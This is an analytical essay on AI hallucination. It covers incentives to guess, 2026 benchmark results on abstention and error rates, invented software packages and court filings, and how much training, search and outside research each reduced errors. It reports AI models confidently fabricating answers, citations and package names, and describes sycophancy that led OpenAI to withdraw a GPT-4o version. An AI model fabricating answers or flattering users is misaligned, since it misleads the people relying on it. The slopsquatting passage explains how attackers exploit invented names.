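Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, said, "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." Xing expects users accustomed to confident answers to leave a chatbot that keeps responding with "I don't know." The quotation comes from a *Science* magazine story that the user sciencehabit reposted on Slashdot in 2025 as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

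### What companies did in practice

Events since 2025 don't support Xing's prediction. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini a month before the preprint, although the model abstained on about half of SimpleQA and scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor. SimpleQA consists of hard questions about obscure facts, which few people often ask a chatbot, so a model can abstain often on the test without annoying most of its users.

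Companies also began to publish scores that penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. They consider this too crude to suit every situation but arguably better than plain accuracy. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

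Amazon's cloud division sells businesses a product called Bedrock Guardrails, which it says can filter out more than 75% of hallucinated responses, according to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). The figure is Amazon's own and doesn't show how many good answers the filter blocks, but Amazon evidently thinks customers will pay for fewer errors.

A model also has options between a confident answer and a refusal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) suggests that it could flag only the date or line of code it is unsure about. Erik Velldal of the University of Oslo takes a similar middle position in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* He says that people want clear answers, but not wrong ones, and that an overcautious model wouldn't be very useful either.

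These examples weaken the claims that markets simply reward guessing and that leaderboards force companies to build models that guess. OpenAI decides what its own training rewards, and it made a small model more cautious while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for caution. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge's review complained that the paper blames the evaluations instead of the technology. The complaint is partly fair, since three of the paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, which could have changed its training much earlier.

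Accuracy scores still penalize caution more than they need to, and a single company has little reason to push for different scoring. The Algorithmic Bridge asks why competing companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their flaws. The companies may not have to agree, because the people who run a benchmark can change its scoring themselves. Many of them work at universities and nonprofits, so outside funders may be able to support the change.

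Even if every benchmark changed, companies would still have to decide how sure their chatbots should be before answering ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify this themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets whatever threshold the company has built in and has no easy way to find out what it is.

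## 2026: where error rates have fallen and where they have not

Outsiders can estimate how readily a model guesses by asking many models the same hard questions and counting how often each gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has done this since November 2025 with its test AA-Omniscience. Researchers have also compared successive models on long answers with citations and on computer code. The gains are large on some of these tasks and close to zero on others.

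### Expert questions without the web

Jackson and colleagues drew the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience from academic and industry sources. The questions covered 42 topics in law, health, business and other fields. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions. Models answer them from memory, without web search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

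The hallucination rate on this test leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so the table's last column also gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. That column and the figures marked "about" are calculated.

| Model | Date and version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025, first version | 54% | 88% | 40% |
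| GPT-5.5 | April 2026, first version | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, first version | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026, first version | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026, version 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, version 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026, version 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026, version 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |

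The September results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and most of the October ones come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the source for Gemini 3 Pro, describes the model's 88% as a share of all answers, which can't be right because the model answered 54% of the questions correctly.

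On the first version of the test, the rate for Google's best model fell from 88% to 15% in about ten months. Per hundred questions, Argon gave about 32 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 4 fewer right ones. OpenAI's rate fell less, from 86% to 51%, but GPT-6 Astra got 6 more questions right per hundred than GPT-5.5. When the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported.

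There is little sign that companies trained their models on the questions Artificial Analysis had published. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, according to Artificial Analysis.

A low rate on this test doesn't always mean a good model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. With only a billion weights, that model can't store many expert-level facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question.

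The rate can rise even when a model improves. Of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32 correctly and gave wrong answers to 22 of those, so its rate was 22/32, or 69%. If it had answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, the rate would have been 22/31, or 71%.

Measured error rates also depend on the choice of questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month although the model was the same, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that version 1.1 also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A cautious model makes few real errors, so faulty questions could have caused many of its apparent ones.

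Strong models now differ widely in how often they hallucinate. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same overall score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, but Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% and Opus 5.5's is 50%. Per hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 12 more wrong ones. It is the better choice for such questions only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 7/12, or about 0.6, of the benefit from a right one.

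OpenAI's newest models tend to guess when they don't know the answer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's.

Some press reports misreported Google's results. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave a figure for Carbon that matches Argon's rate, but Carbon's was 11%.

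### Long answers with citations

A model can't abstain as simply when it writes several paragraphs as when it answers a quiz question. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' test of cited answers, even Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an average hallucination rate of about 30%. Outside programming, the team checked up to five random claims from each answer, which made it harder for a model to improve its score just by writing less.

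Without search, the average hallucination rate of OpenAI's reasoning models on HalluHard fell in a few months from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. It fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in each of the four fields, which are law, research, medicine and programming. HalluHard came out after GPT-5.2, so OpenAI can't have trained the model to do well on it. Models can therefore improve at some tasks before anyone has turned those tasks into a benchmark.

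On legal questions, turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.2's error rate from 46% to between 26% and 34%, though more reasoning didn't always mean fewer errors. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every reasoning setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned for longer, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell as conversations went on, apparently because the questions became narrower.

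Fan and colleagues then asked models 350 short questions to find out what makes them guess. Some questions were about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others were about ones the team had made up. The models were more likely to abstain when the item didn't exist. The team suggests that an obscure item has left a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess.

Smaller models often hallucinate even when asked about things that don't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible but meaningless terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and used them to test six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion weights. The hallucination rate, here the share of questions on which the model didn't abstain, ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%. It averaged 16% on questions about whether the thing existed and 33% on questions about what it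 meant. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their advantage came from a general tendency not to answer.

Leading models show little sign of hallucinating less when they summarize. Voss reports that GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% on Vectara's leaderboard in July 2026, about twice the best rate of late 2025, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3%.

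### Invented software packages

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install, often from public registries where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice, a trick known as slopsquatting.

In 2024 a team led by Spracklen measured how often 16 models did this. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same 40,000 or so programming requests in April 2026. The table gives two versions of the result and how often each model produced no usable code.

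| Model | Invented packages, share of all packages named | Responses with an invented package | Responses with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five models by one measure and the best by the other, because it produced no usable code for almost a third of the requests.

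GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, invented 3.59% of the packages it named, so the best rate hasn't improved in two years. But the weaker models have caught up. In 2024 the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, now matches the commercial models.

The comparison probably overstates the improvement slightly. Churilov looked up every suspicious name in the live registries and excluded correct code in which a package goes by another name. These corrections lowered the 2026 rates by about a fifth, but he could not apply them to the 2024 results.

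However, the five models were not the strongest available. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, and Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and both Claude models without extended reasoning. A leading reasoning model might do better. The result shows a lack of progress among cheap, fast models, which many programmers use, but provides little evidence about the strongest models.

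The danger to users is real but small so far. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach several companies' customers with a single package. But people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. The names on a list that Churilov had accidentally left public were no more likely to be registered than the others. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

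### Public information and the courts

Tests of everyday questions are rarer, and few have been repeated in the same form. In late 2025 the data-graphics site Voronoi reported a finding by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. A single figure can't show a trend, and misrepresentation includes errors other than invented facts.

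In a test that began in 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such answers can mislead people about what they are entitled to, even when they are based on a real web page.

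The most alarming numbers come from court cases. Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions confirming that a court filing contained AI-invented material. Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, counted 116 cases there in May 2025 and 168 in early July. Voss, citing a tracker he doesn't name, gives 1,598 by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. He calls them US cases, but if the tracker is Charlotin's database, the total covers many countries.

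An eightfold rise doesn't show that the models got worse. The count depends on how many people use AI to write filings, how often the AI invents a citation, how often the writer fails to check, and how often someone else notices. Suppose that in one year use grew tenfold, and the share of filings written with AI that contained an invented citation the writer had missed fell by 60%. If judges and opponents also became twice as likely to notice one, the count would rise eightfold (10 × 0.4 × 2).

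Nobody knows the real values, so we can't use the count to judge how accurate the tools are, but it does show that more people are being harmed. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis of the database, which found that people without a lawyer account for most of the US cases. Pfefferkorn thinks it is no wonder that they depend on free or cheap AI tools. Improvements that companies reserve for paying customers would therefore do little for them.

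Professionals keep getting caught too, and the penalties have grown. Voss mentions two US lawyers who had to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, compared with $5,000 in *Mata*. The consulting firm Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund for a A$440,000 report that contained fabricated references. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article that had presented words from an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation from him.

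In all these cases the user bore the consequences of the error. But Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI Overviews, because they were Google's "own statement" and not just search results. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders welcomed the principle, arguing that a company would be liable for mistakes by human writers, and that exempting AI would reward companies for replacing those writers with it.

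Courts elsewhere may not follow the ruling. It also gives Google a strong reason to prevent false statements that damage someone, but a weaker one to fix a wrong date that harms nobody in particular.

### Whether attention or difficulty explains the pattern

This record may be uneven because companies fix the errors that buyers notice and developers measure. A rival explanation is that companies fixed the easy errors first, and the remaining ones are harder.

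AA-Omniscience allows a fairly clean test because every model gets the same questions. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same Intelligence Index score, but their hallucination rates were 15% and 51%. The difficulty of the questions can't explain that gap, because although hard questions limit how many answers a model gets right, it can abstain from them as easily as from easy ones.

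The companies have also moved in different directions. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), while Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%. Since then Google has cut its rate sharply, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus models has risen from 36% for Opus 4.7 to 50% for Opus 5.5. The new version of the test probably didn't cause the rise, since GPT-6 Astra and Argon both had at least slightly lower rates on it. Google and Anthropic have roughly swapped places, whereas the economic model in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* predicted that each company would build on its existing strength.

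This only partly supports the attention explanation, because all three companies face the same public test and sell to similar customers yet made different choices about guessing.

Public scoring no longer excuses a high rate, at least on the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the share of non-correct responses that aren't wrong answers makes up another 5%. Let *m* be the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly and *r* its hallucination rate. One more guess then raises the model's index score only if its chance of being right is above

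1 / (2*m* + 1 − *r*).

This threshold is about 58% for Carbon, with *m* at 0.42 and *r* at 0.11, and about 83% for Opus 5.5, so the index penalizes unsure guesses quite heavily. The two parts together gave Carbon about 1.2 points more than Opus 5.5, enough to explain Carbon's one-point lead when it took first place in October.

In November, Google also promoted another model, Gemini 4 Neon, partly on its record-low hallucination rate in internal tests, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). But GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Carbon on the index the same month with a hallucination rate of 59%, so a company can still reach the top by being strong at other things.

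Invented packages don't fit the difficulty explanation well either. Checking whether a package exists takes one request to a registry, and Churilov's software made 14,821 such requests without an error. Yet these mistakes are also easy for buyers to notice, because the installation fails. Perhaps companies have put little effort into preventing them because a failed installation usually delays a programmer by only a minute. An AI agent that runs its own code would also detect the failure and could correct it, so the model's raw error rate matters less once the product includes such tools. On this evidence, a company makes an error a priority only if buyers both notice it and lose something by it.

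The difficulty explanation does better on long answers with citations, because for every claim the model has to find the right source, read it properly and avoid adding anything. But readers also have trouble spotting these errors, so the attention explanation predicts slow progress too. The models' search tools couldn't open PDFs, though Fan and colleagues' checker could. At least part of the difficulty was therefore a missing feature, which favors the attention explanation.

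Obscure facts are a harder problem. The theory of rare facts predicts that a model trained on text will get many of them wrong unless it abstains, and Fan and colleagues point out that new obscure facts keep appearing. Still, Artificial Analysis recorded a score of 57% for the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, and by the autumn the most accurate model scored 68% on a version without the easiest questions. Models keep learning more facts, and developers largely control how often they guess about the rest.

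Full Fact plans to publish more results over the next year, which could be a better test. The questions it has already published are about current rules and figures that are usually stated plainly on official websites, so they should not be especially hard for a chatbot with web search. If chatbots soon improve on those questions but not on similar unpublished ones, the likely reason would be the attention the published questions received.

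## How much each kind of work contributed

Credit for the fall in hallucination could go to those who invented a method, those who paid for it or the company that put it into a product, and these groups often overlap. The table lists the main methods and tests by date. The third column is based only on the researchers' jobs and acknowledgements, so it can miss general funding that a university received from elsewhere.

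| Work | Who did it | Who paid | Stated aim | Use by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI and DeepMind | AI safety | OpenAI trained InstructGPT and GPT-4 with it |
| Retrieval-augmented generation, 2020 | Facebook, University College London, New York University | Facebook, for its own staff | Updating a model's facts and tracing its answers | The main chatbots use the general approach |
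| TruthfulQA, 2021 | Oxford and OpenAI | OpenAI, for one author and for access to its models | Preventing deception and making models trustworthy enough to use | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic models all took the test |
| WebGPT, 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Answering open questions with quotes people can check | OpenAI added browsing to ChatGPT in 2023 |
| FActScore, 2023 | Universities of Washington and Massachusetts, Allen Institute for AI, Meta | Meta, for its own staff | Measuring errors in long answers | OpenAI tested GPT-5 with its prompts |
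| LongFact, 2024 | Google DeepMind and others | Google, for its own staff | Measuring errors in long answers | OpenAI tested GPT-5 with its prompts |
| Experiment on fine-tuning with new facts, 2024 | Google and the Technion | Google, for its own staff | Finding a cause of hallucination | Meta followed its conclusion in training Llama 3 |
| SimpleQA, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Measuring errors in short answers | OpenAI and Google publish their scores |
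| AbstentionBench, 2025 | Meta | Meta | Testing whether models decline unanswerable questions | OpenAI tested GPT-5 on it |
| HalluHard, 2026 | EPFL in Lausanne and institutes in Tübingen | Coefficient Giving supported one author | Testing long conversations that need sources | None known |

Companies employed at least some of the researchers in nine of the ten cases. HalluHard is the only case with a documented safety funder, and it came out in February 2026, too late to have caused the improvements it measured.

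TruthfulQA is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues worried that models would deceive people by accident, that others would use models to deceive on purpose, and that people would avoid using AI for medical or legal advice because they couldn't trust it. These are safety concerns, though the last is also a commercial one. The researchers thanked OpenAI for access to its models but named no source of funding, so it isn't clear whether the work was funded as safety research.

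The same paper suggested combining human feedback with retrieval, provided the model could avoid unreliable sources. OpenAI published such a system, WebGPT, about three months later. Jacob Hilton co-wrote both papers, so OpenAI was presumably building WebGPT already rather than acting on the suggestion.

Human feedback, which began as a safety technique, is the best reason to count in-house safety research separately. When the method appeared in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no chatbot to sell. According to Delaney and colleagues, reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A lab that cared only about profit might not have hired the researchers who developed the method, or let them spend years on simulated robots and Atari games. Commercial pressure explains why human feedback spread so widely after 2022, but it doesn't explain why the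 method was already available.

### What OpenAI took from outside tests

The GPT-5 system card is the clearest case of a developer using other people's tests of hallucination. OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FActScore and, like both, reported errors as a share of claims. It also used AbstentionBench. OpenAI then used the LongFact and FActScore results to promote the model, citing them in *Introducing GPT-5* as evidence that it was more reliable.

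This shows that OpenAI found the tests useful, but not that it depended on them. The company wrote its own grading instructions and used o3 for the checking. A language model had generated LongFact's questions, so OpenAI could easily have made a substitute. AbstentionBench came out in June 2025, two months before GPT-5, which left little time for it to influence the training. According to the card, OpenAI added the LongFact and FActScore prompts because it was already focusing on long factual answers.

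OpenAI could not have provided an independent check on its own models. Anyone can test another model on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, whereas OpenAI's more realistic test uses private ChatGPT conversations. But much of this independent checking came from two of OpenAI's competitors, Google with LongFact and Meta with AbstentionBench, so it didn't depend on charity.

### Dividing the gain between training and search

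OpenAI ran o3 and gpt-5-thinking on the same questions with and without browsing, so we can divide the improvement between search and changes in the model itself. I'll call those changes "training", although they may include the model's size, its data and how much it writes.

On LongFact's questions about objects, such as people and places, OpenAI found that o3 got 7.9% of its claims wrong without browsing and gpt-5-thinking got 1.4% wrong. With browsing, OpenAI put the rates at 5.1% and 0.8%. Going from o3 without search to GPT-5 with search therefore removed 7.1 percentage points of error. The division depends on which change comes first:

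- If the model changes first, training removes 7.9 − 1.4 = 6.5 points and search removes the other 0.6.
- If search comes first, it removes 7.9 − 5.1 = 2.8 points and training removes the other 4.3.

Training explains between 4.3 and 6.5 of the 7.1 points, or 61% to 92%, depending on whether it is counted after or before search. Neither order is more correct. Search adds less when it is counted second because the better model already avoids many of the errors that search would have prevented.

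Ratios give a steadier answer. Training divided o3's error rate by 5.6 without search and by 6.4 with it, while search divided the rate by 1.5 for o3 and by about 1.8 for GPT-5. The last column of the table uses a logarithmic scale, on which halving the error rate counts the same wherever it starts. Training's share is then

ln(reduction factor from training) / ln(total reduction factor).

| Questions | Total fall, points | Due to training | Due to search | Training's share, log scale |
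|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.2 | 3.8 to 4.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 79% to 87% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.1 | 4.3 to 6.5 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 76% to 81% |
| FActScore, biographies | 23.2 | 4.7 to 20.5 | 2.7 to 18.5 | 55% to 59% |

The ranges for biographies are so wide because either search or the new training would have prevented most of the errors by itself. Search alone cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7%, and training alone cut it to 3.7%. These reductions add up to 39 points, but the two together removed only 23.2, so they must mostly prevent the same errors. With both in place, removing the new training would have raised the error rate by 4.7 points, and removing search would have raised it by 2.7. By the counterfactual standard, each method therefore contributed little to the accuracy of biographies, because the other would have prevented most of the errors anyway.

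On SimpleQA, by contrast, search accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking scored 55%, one point above o3. Web access raised its score by 40 points, to the 95.1% that Fan and colleagues report. Search also nearly erased the difference between large and small models. In OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 90% and 88%. Without search, GPT-4o-mini had trailed GPT-4o by 30 points.

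The results differ because the tests expose different problems. LongFact's questions cover well-documented subjects, and o3's problem there seems to have been making claims beyond what it had learned, which training can correct. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts. Training can teach a model to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer, but a model can get the answer right much more easily by looking it up.

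HalluHard, which requires cited answers to hard questions, falls between the two. GPT-5 without extended reasoning or search had a hallucination rate of 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 with both had a rate of 38.2%. Moving to the newer version lowered the rate by 13 points, then adding reasoning lowered it by 5 and adding search by 15.6. Search therefore accounts for a little under half of the reduction, though making the changes in a different order might alter that share.

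Reading a source correctly seems to depend more on the model than on the search tool. *PaperAsk* (2025), a benchmark for finding and reading research papers, compared GPT-5 and GPT-4o using two sets of search tools. GPT-5 extracted content from papers correctly 88% to 92% of the time, compared with 39% to 51% for GPT-4o. Replacing OpenAI's own search with custom tools added 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5. Both models could search in every case, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having search.

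### How far to trust the division

Choosing o3 as the starting point makes training's contribution look larger. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, got only 1.1% of its claims about objects wrong without browsing. Measured from GPT-4o, the error rate fell by 0.3 points in total, because training raised it by 0.3 and search lowered it by 0.6. Training's share of the improvement in the same charts is therefore 92% if measured from o3, but negative if measured from GPT-4o.

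Other comparisons with GPT-4o are mixed. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of summaries in Vectara's test, barely below GPT-4o's 1.49%. But when Akari Asai tested citations without internet access, GPT-5 invented or garbled half as many as GPT-4o, though it still got 39% wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which reproduces an article from *Nature*. So training did help beyond repairing o3, but how much depends on the task.

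On the hardest grid-world tasks in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' statements against small artificial worlds, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model. Its rate was 15.5%, just below the 17.1% of GPT-5.5 with reasoning. So o3 was not a poor model in general, and the weakness that makes it a convenient baseline seems to be in recalling facts about the real world.

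Results from OpenAI may not hold for other developers either. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gave five companies' cheaper models questions that went beyond what they had learned. Search raised accuracy to 83% for GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, but only to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It improved accuracy little or not at all for Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-5 mini and Grok searched on at least 90% of these questions, and on only 1% of the questions they could answer from memory. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5 mini, which did not receive an instruction discouraging searches.

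Search helps only if the model recognizes that it needs to search, which depends partly on training. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively. Some of the improvement attributed to search in the arithmetic is therefore due to training.

Training accounted for the largest part of the gain on LongFact, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what that training consisted of, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The GPT-5 card mentions filtered data, reinforcement learning and rewards for admitting that a task is impossible, but it doesn't explain what reduced the errors on LongFact. OpenAI might have used factual scores as rewards, as the team at Stanford and the University of North Carolina did in 2023. It might have taught the model to decline to answer when it hadn't learned a fact, as Meta did with Llama 3, or used a method it has never published.

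### Why companies would probably have done it anyway

Delaney and colleagues concluded in 2024 that more honest models would be extremely valuable to companies because they would be more useful. They expected companies to do more research on honesty if early results were promising, but thought companies might not publish it. The small number of company papers on honesty could therefore be due to secrecy as easily as to neglect.

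Publication counts also don't show universities filling a gap left by companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with a group of high-stakes topics that included hallucinations, misinformation and medical use. The study searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant work.

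Dates are stronger evidence. Facebook's retrieval system and Google's REALM both appeared in 2020. Between December 2021 and March 2022, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind each described a system that could search the web. All of this happened before a chatbot mistake had cost any company $100 billion. When so many teams reach an idea at almost the same time, removing any one of them would probably delay it by months rather than years.

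The methods for training models to be accurate show a similar pattern. Before university researchers published their experiments with factual rewards, OpenAI was already using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false to train GPT-4. Several people had independently suggested that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Meta applied this idea to Llama 3 within two months of the experiment that supported it, so its engineers may well have been working on the problem already.

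A simple economic model explains why outside help might change little. Suppose each halving of the error rate costs a company the same amount, so that lowering the rate from *e*₀ to *e* costs *c* ln(*e*₀/*e*). Errors also cost the company *ve* in lost business, where *v* measures how much customers punish them. The company's total cost is lowest when

*e* = *c*/*v*.

The error rate at which the company stops doesn't depend on the starting point *e*₀. If a donor pays for a one-time improvement that halves *e*₀, the company does less work of its own and stops at the same error rate as before. The donation saves the company money but doesn't benefit users, unless it is large enough to bring the error rate below that stopping point.

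In the model, a method that makes every further improvement 20% cheaper lowers the final error rate by 20%. So does a public test that makes customers punish errors 25% more, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. A donor should therefore avoid paying for fixes that a product team is about to make, and consider paying for cheaper general methods or for tests that expose errors.

Retrieval and training on factual scores weaken the claim that outside safety work on a commercial problem is always wasted, because they are general methods that make every later improvement easier. But outside work on a general method still makes little difference if a company would soon have invented it anyway, and the dates suggest that this was usually the case with hallucination.

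### Where earlier or independent work made a difference

Human feedback is the main exception. Researchers introduced it five years before ChatGPT, when it had no obvious commercial use. Without it, companies would have had to rely longer on other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers. Google was already training LaMDA this way, using replies that crowdworkers had checked and rewritten. I would guess a purely commercial industry would have developed something like human feedback within a year or two of wanting to sell chatbots, but there is no good way to check.

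The effect of human feedback on hallucination is less clear than its effect on chatbots in general. InstructGPT made up information half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. But in Meta's FLAME experiment, training for helpfulness added more false claims than true ones. Human feedback certainly helped make chatbots popular, and it may have increased the number of people who saw false answers more than it reduced the share of answers that were false.

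The evidence that early public tests helped is also mixed. TruthfulQA gave three leading developers a common measure before any of them had a mass-market chatbot. But by March 2023 OpenAI had its own private tests of factual accuracy. Companies would have measured hallucination without TruthfulQA, though outsiders would have found it harder to compare their results.

Google's record since late 2025 is the best evidence that a public test can change a company's behavior. The hallucination rate of Google's best model on AA-Omniscience fell sharply after the first results showed the company doing badly. The timing is consistent with the test having influenced Google, but the rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose under the same public scrutiny, so the test can't be the whole explanation. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, is itself a company, and its success suggests that the market can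 supply some independent tests.

Outsiders have a stronger claim to credit when they check what sellers say. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had both promised lawyers protection from hallucinations, and neither had published a test comparable to Stanford's. Delaney and colleagues argue that a company benefits from an evaluation that is easy to pass, and that an auditor that depends on the company for business may be lenient too. They therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluations of dangerous capabilities however much companies spend on them. The same reasoning applies to tests of factual accuracy, so leaving those to sellers is risky. Strauss and colleagues add that only the companies can see the logs that would show how their products fail, and that they have economic and reputational reasons to play down what they find.

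It is harder to show that these checks reduced errors. The LexisNexis upgrade came out before the Stanford study, so the study can't have prompted it. The visible effects were on how the two companies advertised and described their products. In the economic model above, better-informed buyers raise *v*, which should eventually lower the error rate, but nobody has measured whether that happened.

Independent researchers can also help judge how much progress a company has made. A month after GPT-5's release, Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, described OpenAI's progress as "small steps that are good" but far from enough. UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) also quotes his complaint that GPT doesn't say "I don't know" often enough. gpt-5-thinking rarely abstained on SimpleQA, which supports his complaint.

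Academic systems can make a similar contribution by being open. Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar to answer questions about scientific literature using retrieved papers. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it substantially reduced citation hallucinations and that its answers were more helpful than those of human experts about 50% to 70% of the time. Companies had already been selling search-connected chatbots for years, so the idea didn't originate with OpenScholar. But its creators are making the system and its benchmark available to others, who could test which steps prevent errors, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

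The dates suggest that safety-funded work outside companies contributed little to the fall in error rates. In-house safety research contributed more, through human feedback, though human feedback also raised error rates in some ways. The best argument for outside funding is that it supports independent measurement, since companies have less reason to measure error rates honestly.

### Failures that customers do not see

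Markets are well suited to reducing hallucination because it happens often, users can catch at least some of it, and fixing it usually makes the product better. Even so, commercial pressure has worked poorly where nobody checks the output. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and UCLA found more than 146,000 AI-generated fake citations in scientific papers. Checking whether a reference exists usually takes about a minute, and scientists have professional reasons to do it. If they miss errors this simple, ordinary customers are unlikely to notice subtler ones.

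Some customers like sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it could increase sales. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew a version of GPT-4o because of it in spring 2025, and later used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. In early measurements in ChatGPT, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. A company can therefore correct a failure that some customers like, though this one had become so conspicuous that OpenAI had to explain it publicly.

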